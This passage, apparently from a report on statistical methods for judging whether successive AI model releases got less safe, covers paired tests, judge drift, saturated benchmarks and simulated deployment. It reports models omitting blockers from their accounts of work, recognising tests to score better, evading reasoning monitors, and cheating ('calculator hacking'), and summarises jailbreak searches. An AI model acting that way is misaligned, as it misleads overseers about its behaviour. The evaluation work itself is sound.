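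Forty scenarios are too few to certify most of these updates. With a tolerance of five points, for example, the one-sided upper limit on the change is within tolerance only for MiniMax (about 0.5 points), Gemini (about 0.1) and Claude Opus (zero). Average severity also fell significantly for MiniMax and Gemini, so both would pass an intersection-union test on the two metrics. The limit for Claude Opus is unreliable because the old model had only one violation and the new one had none. Even with no failures in 40 scenarios, the upper limit on the new model's failure rate is 8.8%.

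*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive versions of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Every model answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, bias, toxicity and refusals. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points, up or down, from one version to the next, compared with 2.2 points in simulations with no true change. Of the 40 changes, 19 were for the worse.

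Fan and colleagues kept only the totals, so nobody can run a paired test on their results. However, the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two scores' standard errors. Even at that maximum, two of the 19 declines remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons. Both occurred between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, where the error rate rose from 48.7% to 75.3% on truthfulness and from 35.0% to 57.0% on one bias benchmark. Part of this could be a scoring effect, because answers had a limit of 64 tokens (short pieces of text) and one of the three prompt wordings asked for reasoning before the answer. A model that writes longer explanations might reach the limit before it answers.

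The number of independent units can also be too small for any test. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an evolutionary search that repeatedly alters attack prompts and keeps the most successful ones. He ran the search three times against each of four generations of Gemma, Google's open model family. The attacks produced harmful answers at these rates:

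| Model | Attack success (mean of three searches) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 3.7 points |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | 10.6 points |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 1.3 points |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 4.2 points |

All three searches against Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But when two models are compared, there are only 20 ways to divide their six results into two groups of three, so a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10. Mitra originally reported p-values of 0.030 and 0.032, which came from a programming error. He withdrew them in November 2026 and no longer claims significance. A one-sided test planned in advance could reach 0.05, but that would not be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With five searches per model, the one-sided minimum would be 1/252, low enough to pass a Bonferroni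 correction across Mitra's seven categories of harm.

### Worse by one definition and better by another

Fan and colleagues' scores show how much the definition of "worse" matters. Ignoring noise, these are the results for their eight version changes:

| Definition of "worse" | Version changes that meet it |
|---|---|
| Higher error rate on at least one benchmark | 8 of 8 |
| Higher average error rate | 2 of 8 |
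| Higher error rate on all five benchmarks | 1 of 8 |

Every new model had an observed decline on at least one benchmark, so a developer who rejected models for any such decline would never have updated. The only model that declined on all five benchmarks was again Qwen2.5.

The choice of metrics can also reverse the overall result. Two studies, one by Fan and colleagues and one by Mitra, compared Gemma 2 9B with Gemma 3 12B. On the five benchmarks, the average error rate fell by seven points, mostly because of one bias benchmark. Under attack, the rate of harmful answers rose by 15 points. Both results can hold because a model can become less biased on multiple-choice questions and also easier to manipulate.

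With graded scores, the conclusion can also depend on where the evaluator draws the line. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent 726 hostile prompts, half of them with images, to four models and later to their successors. People rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), giving 82,256 ratings. Ford and colleagues conclude that the GPT and Claude models became more vulnerable, because a larger share of attacks produced some harm. Their rating counts give these shares at each threshold:

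| Model | 2 or higher | 3 or higher | 4 or higher | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 15.2% | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6% | 12.7% | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.7% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.1% | 8.2% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62.4% | 53.4% | 37.6% | 22.5% |
| Pixtral Large | 54.9% | 43.4% | 29.2% | 13.6% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 38.6% | 30.9% | 20.5% | 12.7% |
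| Qwen Omni | 33.9% | 26.9% | 18.2% | 8.7% |

GPT-5 received more mildly harmful ratings than GPT-4o but far fewer severe ones, so neither model has first-order dominance over the other. GPT-5's average rating was slightly lower (1.46 against 1.49). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than its predecessor at every threshold except the highest. Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni did better than their predecessors at all four thresholds.

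GPT-5 also answered attacks with far fewer stock refusals, such as "I can't help with that". Raters labelled the response a stock refusal in 62.8% of ratings for GPT-4o, but in only 0.4% for GPT-5. Most of GPT-5's answers engaged with the prompt harmlessly. All the prompts were hostile, so the study could not show whether GPT-5 also gave ordinary users fewer needless refusals.

These comparisons are less certain because seventeen people rated the older models and twelve others rated the newer ones. If the second group was stricter, every new model would look worse. Ford and colleagues used a regression to account for differences between raters. Its standard error is about 0.24 on the log-odds scale when comparing GPT-4o with a newer model, and about 0.06 when comparing GPT-4o with another older model.

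For prompts with images, estimated harm rose by 1.4 for GPT and 1.2 for Claude. Both increases remain statistically significant after a correction for eight comparisons (four model families in two prompt formats). For text-only prompts, estimated harm fell by 0.7 for GPT. These estimates are provisional because the fitting procedure did not fully converge. A better check would have the second group of raters rate a sample of the older answers.

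### How developers report mixed results

These researchers did not have to decide whether to release a model, and they did not set a tolerance for each metric or a rule for combining them. A developer has to make that decision even when the results are mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception or ignoring restrictions. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

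If those two rises are real, the new models are worse by the "at least one" definition. Whether they are worse on average depends on how much an unreported obstacle matters compared with an improper action. The new models would fail an intersection-union test if either rise might exceed its tolerance. As with the GPT-5.5 Instant card, readers can't tell from "about the same" how large a decline each test could have missed.

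OpenAI also reported that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A developer can reasonably test the model with those instructions, since Codex includes them, but the result would not cover customers who use the model without them.

The list of tests can also change between releases. The contents page of OpenAI's September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests for coding deception and a broken search tool. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed "blocker deception" alongside the search-tool test, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a page on blocker deception. When a developer adds or revises a test, it has to run that test on the predecessor to get a baseline.

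For pass-fail metrics, a developer could make such reports much more useful by publishing, for each metric, how many prompts only the new model failed and how many only the predecessor failed. With these counts and the total number of prompts, readers could run the exact McNemar test and check any tolerance themselves. For a shared-output design, they would also need to know how the failures overlap.

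### When the judge changes

Updating the judge between evaluations can make two models' scores incomparable, even with identical prompts. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models graded 977 Portuguese and 1,400 English essays. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer judge, strictness changed by more than chance, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The provider of one of the older judges also cut off access to it partway through the study. The shifts may differ in size for safety scores, but a safety judge can change in the same way.

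If one judge scores several metrics, updating the judge can shift them all at once. In the running example, suppose the developer uses a stricter version of the judge for the new model only, and it fails ten more of that model's answers on each metric, all on prompts that the predecessor passed. The pooled count changes from 39 against 34 to 69 against 34, and its p-value falls from 0.32 to about 0.0004. The developer would see strong evidence of a broad decline, although neither model had changed.

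A more lenient judge is more dangerous for certification. Suppose it passes ten of the 20 answers that counted as new failures on harmful compliance. The upper limit on the rise would then fall from 2.07 points to about 0.9, within the one-point tolerance. The other two metrics already passed, so the developer would certify the new model. The intersection-union test cannot prevent this because its guarantee depends on valid scores for the metric that got worse, and testing more prompts would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

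The simplest solution is to save the predecessor's answers and score them again with the current judge. A developer can also keep a fixed set of answers to detect changes in the judge. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes, and detecting the smallest change took about 100. A safety developer would probably need more. The set should include borderline answers, because a change in strictness has little effect on the scores of answers that are clearly safe or clearly harmful.

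Sunkavalli also used human-graded essays to correct the judges' scores. In one comparison, this reduced a false decline from 133 points to 0.1. The correction fixed the average but did not remove disagreements over individual essays, so it would not make a prompt-by-prompt comparison reliable.

### Saturated tests and prompts chosen from old failures

A test becomes saturated when nearly every model gets the same score. Claude Opus went from one violation on ODCV-Bench to none, so the benchmark cannot show further improvement. Saturation at the worst possible score can hide a decline. In the first version of his study, Mitra counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack. By that measure, attacks involving copyright succeeded 100% of the time against every Gemma generation, so no new model could have looked worse. When he counted only harmful answers, the rates ranged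 from 16% to 34%.

A saturated metric adds no evidence to a joint alarm but can still make a Bonferroni correction stricter. In certification, a pass on it may not show that the new model is safe. Replacing it with a harder test solves both problems if the developer runs both models on the new test.

Prompts chosen because the predecessor failed on them favour the new model. If the developer reuses the predecessor's original answers, the predecessor has failed every prompt in the set, so the new model can only tie or do better. Running the predecessor again makes the comparison fairer, but the set still concentrates on the predecessor's weaknesses.

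Replaying attacks found against an older model can make its successor look much safer than it is. Mitra's search against Gemma 2 found attacks that succeeded 19.0% of the time on that model, but no more than 6.7% of the time when he replayed them on Gemma 3. A new search against Gemma 3 found attacks that succeeded 33.7% of the time. A developer concerned about attackers who adapt should therefore search equally hard for weaknesses in both models. The two searches will find different attacks, so the independent unit is the whole search rather than the prompt.

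Even these rates depend on the judge. Mitra had a larger model check 46 answers that his judge had called harmful, and the larger model agreed on 34. Across all 52 answers in the check, the two judges' agreement on harm was only slightly better than chance.

### When the new model recognises tests more often

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

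In this invented example, the predecessor fails on 5% of real requests and the new model on 6%. Both models always pass when they recognise a test, which the predecessor does on 10% of test prompts and the new model on 40%. Recognition is equally likely on easy and hard prompts. The measured failure rates are then

0.90 × 5% = 4.5% for the predecessor and 0.60 × 6% = 3.6% for the new model.

The new model is one point worse in use but looks almost one point better in testing. If it detects tests on several metrics, its scores on all of them may improve together, and this shared error will look like evidence of safety in a joint test. Larger samples do not help, because they only make the estimate of behaviour under test more precise.

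Developers can report results separately for prompts on which a model shows signs of recognising a test. This is only a partial check, because a model may recognise a test without showing it. The two models may also recognise different prompts, so their results would be compared on different sets. Prompts that neither model can easily distinguish from real requests would be better.

### Forecasts from simulated deployment

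Such prompts can come from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI researchers tested on four releases in the GPT-5 series. They took conversations with the current model, removed its latest reply, and had the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader then counted each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers checked their forecasts by using the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

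Models took the simulated conversations for tests far less often than they did traditional evaluations, and about as often as they did conversations in real use. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulations predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Some categories also had an older test built from prompts that had caused earlier failures. For those categories, the simulations were right 92% of the time and the older test 54%.

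The forecasts were less useful when little had changed. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but not overall (p = 0.66). Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was more accurate in 8.

A joint verdict depends on every important forecast being reliable. If each of 11 forecasts had an independent 84% chance of getting the direction right, all 11 would be right only about 15% of the time. A failure can also be much more common than predicted. For a form of cheating called calculator hacking, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer that relied on that forecast could have approved a model that cheated far more often than the developer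 was willing to tolerate.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer could reduce their effect on a comparison by having both models write new replies in the same simulator. Errors that affect both models equally would cancel out, and the developer could use the paired tests described earlier, treating each conversation as a unit.

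Rare failures would still require very large samples. If a failure rises from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 replies and the two models never fail in the same conversation, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 186,000 conversations for a paired test at the 5% level with 80% power, before any correction for other metrics. Real traffic also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation. They recommend using recent conversations, which are more likely to resemble those the new model will face.
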